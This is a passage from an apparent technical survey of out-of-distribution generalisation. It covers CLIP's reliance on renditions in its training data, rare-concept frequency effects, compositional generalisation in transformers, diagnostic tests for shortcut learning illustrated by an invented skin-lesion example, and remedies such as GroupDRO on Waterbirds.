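| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million training photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. The uncleaned test sets would have understated the effect, because on them the model trained only on photographs scored 22.0% on renditions instead of 17.8%.

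Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared models trained only on photographs with models trained on random LAION samples of the same size, from 4 million to 57 million images. At every size, the photograph-trained models reached only about 40% of the others' accuracy on most rendition tests, so adding photographs did not close the gap. The researchers conclude that CLIP's apparent success on new domains came largely from training on those domains.

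Their result and the 2023 result are consistent. Removing the closest matches lowers accuracy only slightly if millions of other renditions remain, but removing nearly all renditions lowers it by more than half. The 17.8% accuracy is still far above chance, which would be below 1% on these tests, so a network does learn something about drawings from photographs. That figure may be slightly too high because some renditions probably slipped into the photograph set. On a sample with equal numbers of photographs, renditions and ambiguous pictures, 5% of the images that the strict classifier accepted as photographs were something else.

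The researchers did not control which objects appeared in each set, so swapping photographs for renditions may also have changed how often particular animals or tools appeared. This is unlikely to explain the 23-point gain on renditions, because accuracy on photographs hardly changed.

#### Mixing photographs and renditions

The random LAION sample shows how few renditions a model needs. The researchers estimate that 7.9% to 13.9% of LAION's pictures are clear renditions, so a sample of 57 million contains about 4.5 to 8 million. The model trained on that sample, which also included an unknown number of ambiguous pictures, came within about a point of the one trained on 13 million.

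Mayilvahanan and colleagues then varied the proportions while keeping the total fixed. They put the best ratio of renditions to photographs between 1:3 and 1:1 in the body of the article, but between 1:1 and 3:1 in the caption to the graph. The accuracies in the table don't show which range is right, because no mixture there has more renditions than photographs. Only 1:1 is in both ranges. "Best" here means best for someone who cares equally about both domains.

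Another experiment started with a fixed number of photographs and gradually added renditions. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Networks seem to learn features from photographs that are also useful for renditions, and then need only a modest number of renditions to apply them. But adding a few renditions still raised accuracy on renditions more than adding a much larger number of photographs did.

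### Whether texture explains the missing domain

A sceptic could say that these models failed on drawings because they relied on texture, which drawings lack. On that view, the failure is shortcut learning, and the missing drawings matter only because training on them would have discouraged the shortcut.

The sceptic's objection is hard to dismiss because Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted pictures mainly by texture. They counted a picture as natural if it preserved fine surface detail and as a rendition if its surfaces were flat or simplified. Moving from natural pictures to renditions therefore removes the cue that ImageNet classifiers are known to favour. The stylised-picture experiment by Geirhos and colleagues also supports the sceptic. Their network trained on repainted pictures coped well with ordinary photographs, which it had never seen in ImageNet training, so an unfamiliar domain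 may do little harm to a network that uses shape.

Still, texture is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Unlike these models, a network that had learned only texture would score close to chance on flat drawings and gain little from extra photographs when learning to recognise renditions.

The loss also seems too large to come from reliance on texture alone. When Burgert and colleagues reduced texture in photographs with a smoothing filter, even a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy. The CLIP model trained on photographs alone was only 45% as accurate on renditions as on photographs. The model trained on 16 million renditions did slightly better on them than on photographs, so renditions are not harder in themselves. The comparison with the smoothed photographs is rough, because the filter left about half of the texture in place and the networks and test pictures differed.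 But besides changing texture, drawings exaggerate proportions, reduce limbs to single lines and leave out shading and background, and any of these changes could make a network that recognises animals by shape fail.

Adding drawings to the training set fills the coverage gap and also makes texture a less reliable guide to the label, so the swapping experiment cannot show which change caused the improvement. Mayilvahanan and colleagues briefly mention shortcut learning and conclude that more photographs alone do not cure it, but they do not report testing whether their models preferred texture to shape. A cleaner experiment would scramble the textures of photographs without adding anything that looks like a drawing. Repainting photographs in the style of paintings would not work, because it produces a kind of rendition.

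Calling texture a spurious cue is also somewhat artificial here. If the training images are all photographs, every cow has both a cow's outline and a cow's hide, so the network can't learn from them which to rely on when one is missing. Relying on texture, to the extent that it contributes to the failure, is one way a network can fill that gap.

### Rare concepts

A training set can include every domain and still contain very few pictures of some objects. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how this affects model performance. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects and scenes, from 27 test datasets. For each concept, they searched five training collections of 3 million to 400 million pictures and counted the pictures in which the caption mentioned the concept and an automatic tagger also found it in the image. They compared these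 counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models.

Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \alpha + \beta \log_{10} n,$$

where $n$ is the number of matching training pictures and $\beta$ is the gain from ten times as many. The table gives average accuracy for three of the CLIP models. The first two differ in size and learned from LAION-400M, and the third learned from a collection of 3 million.

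| Matching pictures per concept | ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | ResNet-50, 3 million pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 46.4% | 58.9% | 13.9% |
| 10–100 | 50.5% | 62.4% | 20.2% |
| 100–1,000 | 56.0% | 67.6% | 32.9% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 65.0% | 76.7% | 44.3% |

The first model's accuracy rises by 18.6 points over three tenfold increases in training pictures per concept, or about 6 points per increase. For a concept that starts with 10 pictures, the first 6 points require 90 more, the next 6 require another 900, and the next 6 another 9,000. Each additional point requires about 45% more pictures than the concept already has, since $10^{1/6.2} \approx 1.45$. That means four or five new pictures for a concept with 10, and about 450 for a concept with 1,000. A gain of 10 points requires about 40 times as many pictures as the concept already has.

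The straight line is only an approximation, because this model gains 4.1, 5.4 and then 9.0 points from the three tenfold increases, more each time. Even so, if those increases add 90, 900 and 9,000 pictures, the number of added pictures per point gained rises from about 22 to 166 and then 1,000.

Udandarao and colleagues checked several other explanations for the trend. Common concepts are more likely to have training pictures that resemble the test pictures, so the researchers analysed a model trained on LAION without the 50 million pictures most similar to a test set. Accuracy fell, but the trend remained. It also appeared in a model trained only on computer-generated pictures and captions, which had a different mix of concepts, and it held with different test phrases, with two modified training objectives, and when concepts were counted from captions or images alone. The evidence was weaker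 for models that generate images. Existing human ratings showed inconsistent trends, so the researchers ran a small study in which volunteers judged generated portraits of 360 public figures, and the trend reappeared.

These checks do not rule out that rare concepts are harder for other reasons. Many of the rarest ones in LAION are bird species and aircraft models, such as Cassin's finch and the Airbus A310, which a classifier can easily confuse with similar species or models however many pictures it was trained on. Isolating the effect of frequency would require changing the number of training pictures of a concept and retraining the model.

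Udandarao and colleagues' results on Let It Wag!, a separate test they made from the 290 rarest concepts, allow a partial check of the log-linear trend. Three CLIP designs each had one version trained on LAION-400M and another on LAION-2B, which is about five times as large. If every concept became five times as common, the trend would predict a gain of a little over 4 points, because $\log_{10} 5 \approx 0.7$. The actual gains were 8.9, 5.1 and 4.4 points. The prediction is of the right order of magnitude, though the training runs may have differed in other ways.

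The counts also miss many examples. The smaller LAION-400M model in the table scored 47.4% on concepts with a count of zero, slightly more than on those with 1 to 10. Some of the zero-count concepts probably appeared in pictures that the tagger or the caption search overlooked. For others, the model may have used related concepts or the wording of the concept's name. The zero row therefore does not measure how well CLIP handles concepts absent from its training data.

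Collecting more pictures from the web in the same way is an inefficient remedy because it would mostly add pictures of things that are already common. More than two thirds of the concepts appeared an almost negligible number of times relative to the size of the collections, and the same concepts tended to be rare in all of them. The correlations between concept counts in four of the collections ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, although different teams had assembled and filtered them differently.

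Model size also affects accuracy on rare concepts, even when the training data stay the same. Among CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, ViT-B/32 scored 66.6% on ImageNet and 41.8% on the rarest concepts. The largest model, with about 17 times as many parameters, scored 80.1% and 63.5%, which narrowed the gap between the two tests from 25 points to 17. In the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, larger networks did worse on rare groups, but in those groups a strong spurious cue pointed to the wrong label. Pictures of a rare bird usually contain no such misleading cue, and a larger network can make better use of the few available.

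### Missing combinations

The number of possible combinations grows so quickly that no training set can include them all. Six operations, each used once, can be arranged in 720 orders. People who know how to sort a list and how to remove its duplicates can do one after the other the first time someone asks. The problem of compositional generalisation is whether a network can do the same.

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each task gave the network a string of letters and the names of several functions to apply to it in order. The researchers trained on 80% of the possible sequences of functions and tested on the remaining 20%. "Direct" models learned only from the final answers, while "step-by-step" models also learned from the string each function produced.

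In the strictest version, each of six functions replaced every letter according to its own random table. Direct models learned the training sequences perfectly and gave the right answer for 90–100% of new strings put through those sequences. On new sequences they scored exactly 0%, even when the sequences had only two functions. Step-by-step models were almost always right.

The direct models did not need to learn the individual functions. Suppose the first function turns "a" into "q" and the second turns "q" into "m". The training data show only that "a" becomes "m" under this pair, so a model can store one combined table per pair. This fits the training data as well as true composition does, but the model has no table for a pair missing from training. A transformer with four times as many layers showed much the same pattern. Intermediate answers help because they break an unfamiliar sequence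 of functions into familiar steps, each applying one function to one string.

In an earlier controlled study by Ramesh and colleagues from 2024, direct models trained on random letter tables had limited success but did not fail completely. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that some of the score came from sequences used in training, which the reported averages included. Another part may have come from padding short sequences with an "identity" function, which returns its input unchanged. Moving this function to another position creates a new sequence but not a new task.

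Pruthi and colleagues use the term composition equivalence when two different sequences of functions always, or often, give the same result. It also arises without padding. Their second set of functions includes "sort", which puts letters in alphabetical order, and "mode", which returns the most frequent letter. Sorting a string does not change its most frequent letter, and sorting a single letter does nothing, so the two functions give the same answer in either order. A model trained on one order can therefore succeed on the other without composing the functions.

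One experiment measured the effect of overlap between training and test data by grouping equivalent sequences and varying how many groups appeared in both. With no shared groups, direct models scored 0.4% to 4%, depending on the run. When every test sequence had an equivalent in training, they scored 70% to 78%. Gemma 3, a language model with a billion parameters, showed the same pattern after further training.

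The result depends on catching even weak equivalences. The researchers counted two sequences as equivalent if their outputs matched for at least 1% of strings. When they required 95% instead, the direct model scored 84% on a test that supposedly shared nothing with training, because the higher threshold missed many partial matches. Similar overlap can go unnoticed in a benchmark that counts any sequence absent from training as new. Pruthi and colleagues propose counting a combination as new only if it requires an input-output rule that no training combination follows.

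Pruthi and colleagues found signs of the same effect in Llama 3 8B, a general language model, when it had to predict the output of short programs. Further training on other programs that did the same thing as the test programs raised accuracy substantially, while training on programs that did different things helped only a little. Replacing the function names with random strings made no difference, so the model was not just matching names to outputs. Programs written for real tasks differ in many ways at once, and the researchers do not attribute the whole improvement to functional equivalence.

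The other factor they studied was module coverage, meaning how well training shows each function in the positions and next to the neighbours that it has in testing. For positions, they measured the mismatch as

$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{i} P_{\text{test}}(T_j = i)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{test}}(T_j = i)}{P_{\text{train}}(T_j = i)},$$

where $k$ is the length of the sequence and $P(T_j = i)$ is the share of sequences with function $i$ in position $j$. Suppose there are two functions, and the first position holds them equally often in training but in a 90:10 ratio in testing. That position contributes 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.37 to the sum. If the training ratio is 10:90, it contributes about 1.76. If a function never occupies the position in training but does so in testing, the contribution is infinite. Unlike diversity shift as Ye and colleagues first defined it, this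 measure therefore also registers values that are rare in training, not only those that are absent.

Accuracy fell steadily as this mismatch grew, for both direct and step-by-step models. Step-by-step models also did well only on sequences about as long as those in training, mainly because changing the length put functions in positions where they had rarely appeared during training. Intermediate answers therefore help a model with new combinations, but training still has to show each function in enough settings.

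Architecture also affected the result. Some of the transformers encoded each symbol's absolute position, such as third or fourth, and others encoded the distances between symbols. Although both kinds were trained on the same sequences, the step-by-step models with absolute positions were more sensitive to changes in where functions appeared, particularly with the random letter tables.

Poor coverage can also create a shortcut. If one function nearly always comes first in training, its position becomes a cue to what the model should do, and that cue fails when the function moves. Equivalent sequences made accuracy fall more steeply, since they give a model more ways to reach the right answer without following the steps. On the string functions, step-by-step models sometimes gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate ones. On the random letter tables, which allow no equivalent sequences,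 the final answer was right exactly as often as the full series of steps.

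## Finding out which mechanism caused a failure

A developer whose classifier fails on new data usually has the classifier, its training data and some of the failing inputs. The developer can use these to run four tests that help distinguish a shortcut from a coverage gap. Each test can mislead in a different way, so they work best together.

Suppose engineers train a network on photographs of 5,000 melanomas and 20,000 harmless skin lesions. Doctors at the clinics that supplied the photographs often draw an ink mark beside a lesion that worries them, so 80% of the melanomas have ink beside them, but only 1% of the harmless lesions do. On new photographs from these clinics, the network wrongly flags 8% of harmless lesions as melanoma. At a new clinic, it wrongly flags 400 of 1,000 harmless lesions, or 40%.

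The new clinic marks every lesion with ink and treats many lesions on palms and soles, where the skin has ridges. The network flags 220 of the 400 harmless lesions on palms and soles (55%) and 180 of the 600 elsewhere on the body (30%). At the old rate, it would have flagged 80 of these 1,000 lesions, which leaves 320 false alarms to explain.

### Edit the suspected cue

In a counterfactual edit, the engineers change one cue in each picture, leave the lesion alone, and compare the network's answers before and after. If the network relies on the cue, its answers should move in the direction the cue indicates, on both familiar and new pictures. If the failure comes from a coverage gap, most answers should stay the same, because the edit leaves the picture as unfamiliar as before.

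In the invented case, the engineers digitally replace the ink with the surrounding skin. False alarms fall from 220 to 160 on palms and soles, where the rate is still 40%, and from 180 to 54 on the rest of the body, where the rate is now 9%, close to the old rate. Removing the ink eliminates 186 of the 320 extra false alarms and leaves 134, nearly all of them on palms and soles. The engineers also draw ink beside unmarked harmless lesions from the old clinics, which raises the false alarm rate on those lesions from 8% to 28%.

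This split is approximate because ink has less effect on palms and soles. If all 1,000 lesions had been elsewhere on the body, the network would have flagged about 300 of them with ink and 90 without it. Ink would then account for 210 false alarms instead of 186.

An edit may change the network's answer only because the retouched skin looks unfamiliar. The engineers check for this by retouching an equally large patch of plain skin, which changes only 4 of the 1,000 answers. An edit can also damage the intended feature, for instance if the ink touches the lesion's border. If an edit has no effect, the network may still rely on a second cue that gives the same answer, such as a ruler beside the lesion.

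Accuracy on a mixed test set can also hide the effect. Removing ink pushes the network toward "harmless" for every lesion, which prevents false alarms but makes the network miss some melanomas, and the two changes can cancel out.

The test also requires someone to guess the cue. *UNMASK* automates this step for text. A language model reads batches of unlabelled training examples, proposes surface patterns that the task does not logically require, and writes a true-or-false rule for each one. A program can then check any text for the pattern without running the language model again. A separate model produces the counterfactual edits.

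Varying the strength of a cue can provide more evidence than switching it on or off. *SpurAudio* (2026) tested methods that learn a new class of sound from one or five recordings. Accuracy fell when the background of a test recording matched the backgrounds of recordings from other classes, and fell further when these matches were more common.

### Locate the input relative to the training data

This test measures how unfamiliar each failing input is, rather than how much whole datasets differ. The engineers can run it with nearest neighbours, using a general pretrained network to turn every picture into a list of numbers and then measuring the distance from a failing picture to the closest training picture. The same distances for held-out pictures from the old clinics show what is normal. The engineers can also run it with a corpus search, using captions, keywords or patient records to count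 the training examples that have a given property.

A domain classifier learns to tell training inputs from new ones, like the network that Ye and colleagues used to compare datasets. Suppose it trains on equal numbers of each and gives accurate probabilities. If $d(x)$ is the probability it gives that an input $x$ is new, then

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \frac{d(x)}{1 - d(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are how common such inputs are in the training data and the new data. A value of 0.5 means that the input is equally common in both, and 0.99 means that it is 99 times as common in the new data.

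A coverage gap should cause failures mostly on inputs that are rare in the training data. A shortcut should also cause failures on inputs that closely resemble many training examples, if the cue the model relies on points to the wrong answer.

The engineers first cover the ink in both sets of harmless lesions so that the domain classifier cannot use it. The classifier then gives a typical picture of a palm or sole a $d$ of 0.998, which means such pictures are about 500 times as common at the new clinic as in training. For the rest of the body, $d$ is about 0.38, so those pictures are, if anything, more common in training. This matches the patient records, which show that only 12 of the 20,000 harmless training lesions were on a palm or sole. The false alarms that remained after the first test are therefore mostly in a region that the training data hardly covered.

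An unfamiliar input does not prove that a coverage gap caused the failure. A new camera's colour balance can make every picture easy to identify as new without affecting the network's answers. A coverage gap can also go unnoticed, because a combination of features that was missing from training may look familiar if the measured distance from the training data depends mainly on the individual features, which did appear there.

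The failing network's confidence is a poor substitute for these methods. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Position* that a classifier trained only on familiar classes cannot be expected to identify out-of-distribution inputs. The skin-lesion network learned to separate melanomas from harmless lesions, a task that did not require it to detect whether its training images had included soles of feet.

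### Look for the intended feature inside the model

A network may detect the intended feature and still give the wrong answer because a spurious cue outweighs it. To check for this, the engineers use a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of the values in one of the network's internal layers. This probe predicts whether a lesion has an irregular border, which dermatologists have recorded for each picture. The engineers train it on familiar pictures and then test it on the pictures on which the network fails.

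If the probe still works on the failing pictures, the information is available but the network's later layers give it too little weight, which suggests a shortcut. Retraining only the last layer may then fix the failure. If the probe works on familiar pictures but not on the failing ones, the network probably never learned to extract the feature from pictures of that kind, which suggests a coverage gap.

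In the invented case, the probe is right for 88% of held-out pictures from the old clinics. On the new clinic's pictures, it is right for 61% of those showing palms and soles, where guessing would give 50%, and 86% of those showing the rest of the body. The network might represent borders differently on ridged skin, so the engineers train another probe on pictures of palms and soles alone. It reaches only 65%, so most of the information seems to be missing.

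Probes can also learn shortcuts. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that linear probes often achieve high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely correlate with the property of interest. Melanomas often have irregular borders, and most of the training melanomas have ink beside them, so a probe could appear to detect irregular borders when it is detecting ink. The engineers avoid this by training the probe on pictures in which ink is equally common beside irregular and regular borders.

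A poor probe result is harder to interpret because a strong shortcut may also cause it. Through gradient starvation, the shortcut can stop the network from learning the intended feature at all, but then the probe should do badly on familiar pictures too. A good result shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

### Add a few targeted examples

The last test is to retrain the network with a few examples chosen to fix the suspected problem, and to compare the improvement with that from adding the same number of ordinary examples. The comparison is needed because any extra data may help a little.

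Targeted examples can fill a gap and weaken a shortcut at the same time. Adding drawings to a collection of photographs, for example, does both. To separate these effects, the engineers prepare two sets of 500 pictures, each half melanomas and half harmless lesions. One set contains harmless lesions with ink and melanomas without it, all from familiar parts of the body. The other contains lesions on palms and soles, with ink as common for each diagnosis as in the original training data.

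The table shows the resulting false alarms at the new clinic, where every lesion still has ink beside it.

| Pictures added to training | Palms and soles (400 lesions) | Rest of the body (600 lesions) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 220 | 180 | 400 |
| 500 ordinary pictures | 216 | 176 | 392 |
| 500 that break the link with ink | 172 | 84 | 256 |
| 500 of palms and soles | 116 | 174 | 290 |

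Training on pictures that break the link with ink prevents 136 more false alarms than training on the ordinary pictures, and training on pictures of palms and soles prevents 102 more. After training on palms and soles, the network flags 29% of harmless lesions there, about the same as on the rest of the body, so lesions on ridged skin were not inherently harder to classify. Reliance on ink explains almost all the extra errors on the rest of the body, while on palms and soles a coverage gap contributes more than reliance on ink does.

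Such mixtures are probably common, since real applications often combine several types of shift, as Jiang and Teney note in *OOD-Chameleon*.

*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) shows how much the choice of added data can matter. Its models learn which of two answers is better from training data in which spurious features help predict the winner. On test data where those features carried no information, accuracy was 71.0% without extra examples, 77.1% with 100 added ties (pairs with no winner), and 80.2% with 100 specially selected ties. Reaching the same level without selection took 300 ties. This differs slightly from the test described here because it compares selected ties with other ties instead of ordinary pairs.

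When the model learned from all the available ties, its accuracy on data like the training data fell from 86.0% to 84.2%, because it relied less on cues that still worked on that data. A small loss like this is a further sign of a shortcut, since filling a coverage gap would not lower accuracy on familiar inputs for the same reason.

Retraining can also mislead. Results vary between training runs, so a small gain means little unless it recurs. The added examples may teach a new shortcut, as when McCoy and colleagues added one kind of passive sentence to BERT's training data. If all the added pictures of palms and soles had shown harmless lesions, the network might have learned that ridged skin means "harmless". It would then have raised fewer false alarms but missed melanomas.

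### Why an average score hides the answer

We can't tell from the new clinic's 40% false alarm rate whether ink or ridged skin caused the extra errors. Averaging over many models and inputs can even hide a harmful shortcut.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. The two usually rose together, and on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. Accuracy on ImageNet, the familiar data, explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2. Changing the architecture, the length of training or the amount of ordinary training data moved models along the line but rarely off it.

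Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simple model with two classes, each a round cloud of points. The shift multiplies the distance between the classes by $\alpha$ and the spread within each by $\gamma$, and also moves the classes in a random direction. With many features, a linear classifier then satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}),$$

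where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. If $\alpha$ is 0.7 and $\gamma$ is 1, a classifier with 90% accuracy on familiar data scores about 82% on new data, and one with 95% scores about 88%.

The proof requires the random direction to be independent of what the classifier learned. A failing shortcut violates this condition because training makes the classifier rely on the cue that later changes. Miller and colleagues also found exceptions in real data. Among models with 95% accuracy on tissue images from hospitals in the training data, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

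Researchers often took the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues instead that this relationship appears because many popular test sets lack the changes in spurious correlations that would do harm.

#### Searching for hidden failures

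Marzyeh Ghassemi's group at MIT looked for failures from spurious correlations inside existing test sets (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*). According to Ghassemi, the model that did best on average could be the worst on 6 to 75% of the new data (reported in Jarvis, 2026, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*).

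Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the familiar data and measure each one's accuracy on held-out familiar data.
2. Record which models classify each new example correctly.
3. Fix a subset size, then search for the new examples on which accuracy correlates most negatively with familiar accuracy. The search gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty that keeps their total near the chosen size.
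4. Check the correlation on models that the search did not use.

The table shows the largest subsets found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column uses only the models' rank order, so a few extreme models cannot dominate it.

| New data | Correlation, all examples | Largest subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
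| Online comments | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday objects | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camera traps | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Ghassemi's range matches the sizes of these subsets, with the chest X-ray figure rounded to 75%. But a negative correlation means only that models with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to do worse on the subset, not that the best model became the worst. The claim that the best became the worst fits a smaller set of 30,000 chest X-rays, 42% of the total, where both correlations are −0.99 and the models' order is almost exactly reversed. It does not fit the sketches behind the 6% figure, because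 their rank correlation is positive.

Selecting noise is a serious risk, because a search through 70,000 examples is bound to find some on which good models failed by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore measured the final correlations on held-out models. For the chest X-rays, they also used held-out models from different architecture families, which changed the strength of the correlation but not the conclusion. Random subsets kept a positive correlation in nearly every case. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that very small selections, such as the one for sketches, may still be noisy.

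Held-out models do not protect against wrong labels, because all the models are tested on the same examples. If a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", better models are more likely to answer "cat" and be marked wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues also examined the examples that models misclassified most often, and usually found correlations near zero. They conclude that their method does not confuse spurious correlations with general difficulty. This check is weaker than it looks, because almost every model fails on the hardest examples, which leaves little variation to correlate.

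Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data rose together on a version of Colored MNIST with few wrong labels, but moved in opposite directions when there were many. In another comparison, the reversal did not occur if training stopped before the models had fitted all the wrong labels.

The content of the subsets is some evidence of real structure. Chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. In the camera-trap pictures, the method tended to select partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while the pictures it left out resembled the training data. That looks more like a coverage gap. But Salaudeen and colleagues did not find the negative correlations when they chose the pictures farthest from the training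 data, as measured by CLIP. Developers can therefore use OODSelect to find examples to investigate, but those examples still need the four tests.

#### Whether a new dataset detects known shortcuts

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, measured how much ten question-answering models relied on previously documented shortcuts. The models answer a question by copying words from a passage, and all were trained on the SQuAD dataset. One known shortcut is to choose an answer close to words that also appear in the question. For each shortcut, the team split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it cannot, then calculated the relative drop in accuracy between the two groups.

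They ranked the models by reliance on five shortcuts and by accuracy on five other datasets, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Dataset used to rank the models | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD itself | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
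| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

Two of the five supposedly harder tests were much worse at revealing shortcuts than an ordinary test on familiar data. Even a fairly high τ did not guarantee that the top-ranked model was a good choice. The model that scored best on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions had 23% higher average reliance on shortcuts than the model that relied on them least.

Different datasets can share the same shortcuts, so relying on one may raise a model's score on new data. Štefánik and colleagues trained the same kind of model on each dataset and measured its reliance on the shortcuts found in SQuAD. Accuracy dropped about five times as much after training on TriviaQA or SearchQA as after training on SQuAD. TriviaQA was still the best dataset for detecting shortcuts, so a dataset's value for training does not indicate its value for testing. *Think Twice* (2024) had already found that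 methods meant to reduce shortcuts could produce gains on new question-answering datasets that reduced reliance on those shortcuts did not explain.

The study used only ten models, so small differences in τ mean little, and it covers only shortcuts that were already known. But its method of splitting familiar data by whether a known shortcut works requires no new dataset and avoids much of the unfamiliarity that complicates other tests.

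## Remedies for reliance on spurious cues

Collecting more data from the same source leaves a spurious correlation in place, because the new examples follow it about as often as the old ones. In Hongmin Li's model, extra data only made a learner more certain to adopt the shortcut.

Remedies for reliance on spurious cues change the training method or the inputs rather than the amount of data. Developers can give rare examples more influence, penalise rules that work differently in different settings, or retrain the part of the network that weighs its features. They can also edit the cue itself, either in the training data or in each new input.

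### The Waterbirds dataset

Much of this research uses Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forests, lakes and oceans. In the training set, about 95% of landbirds have a land background and 95% of waterbirds have a water background:

| | Land background | Water background |
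|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of these 4,795 pictures correctly, or 95%. Ten times as many pictures in the same proportions would include 560 waterbirds on land instead of 56, but the rule would still score 95%.

In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough pictures to measure accuracy in all four groups. Researchers report the lowest of the four accuracies, called the worst-group accuracy. They usually also report an average that weights each group by its share of the training set.

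### Rebalancing and worst-group training

Waterbirds on land are only 1.2% of the training pictures, so they have little influence on the average error that ERM minimises. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) instead minimises the error of whichever group is currently worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$, and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and updates the network in proportion to those weights.

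This objective, like extra weight for rare groups, loses much of its effect once a network fits every training picture. On the CelebA portraits, GroupDRO and ERM both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues then added a much stronger penalty on large weights, which kept the networks from fitting every training picture. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 84.6% with GroupDRO but fell to 21.3% with ERM, which kept average error low by letting error rise on the rare groups.

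Small groups are also easier to overfit. The researchers therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training puts more weight on the smaller group. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

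The final comparison used tuned versions of all the methods, including simple upweighting, which samples every group equally often. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the spurious cue is a negation word such as "never", which often accompanies a contradiction.

| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Upweighting | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
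| MNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

The gain has a price where the cue still works. GroupDRO's average accuracy on Waterbirds was 93.5%, compared with 97.0% for ERM.

An even simpler method discards pictures until every group is as small as the smallest. For Waterbirds, that leaves 4 × 56 = 224 pictures, less than 5% of the training set. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that a network trained this way reached 89.1% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 87.1% for their own runs of GroupDRO. Over four datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 78.8% with subsampling and 80.5% with GroupDRO, and each pass through the data took 5 minutes with subsampling and 39 with GroupDRO. GroupDRO was clearly better only on MNLI, where it led by 9 points. Discarded data cannot explain that lead, because upweighting kept all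 the data and did about as badly as subsampling.

The same experiments cast doubt on the accuracy usually reported for ERM before any remedy is applied. With careful tuning, Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from ERM alone. They chose the settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a validation set (a separate set of examples for comparing models), which requires group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 14.9 for GroupDRO and 10.4 for subsampling. Group labels therefore matter at least as much for choosing a model as for training it. The Waterbirds validation set is also unusually helpful because it splits each kind of bird evenly between backgrounds.

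#### When nobody has labelled the groups

Most datasets have no group labels, so several methods infer them. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network briefly, treats the examples this network misclassifies as the ones that contradict the cue, and trains a second network with those examples repeated. In Idrissi and colleagues' tests, JTT averaged 74.1%, barely more than ERM's 73.5%.

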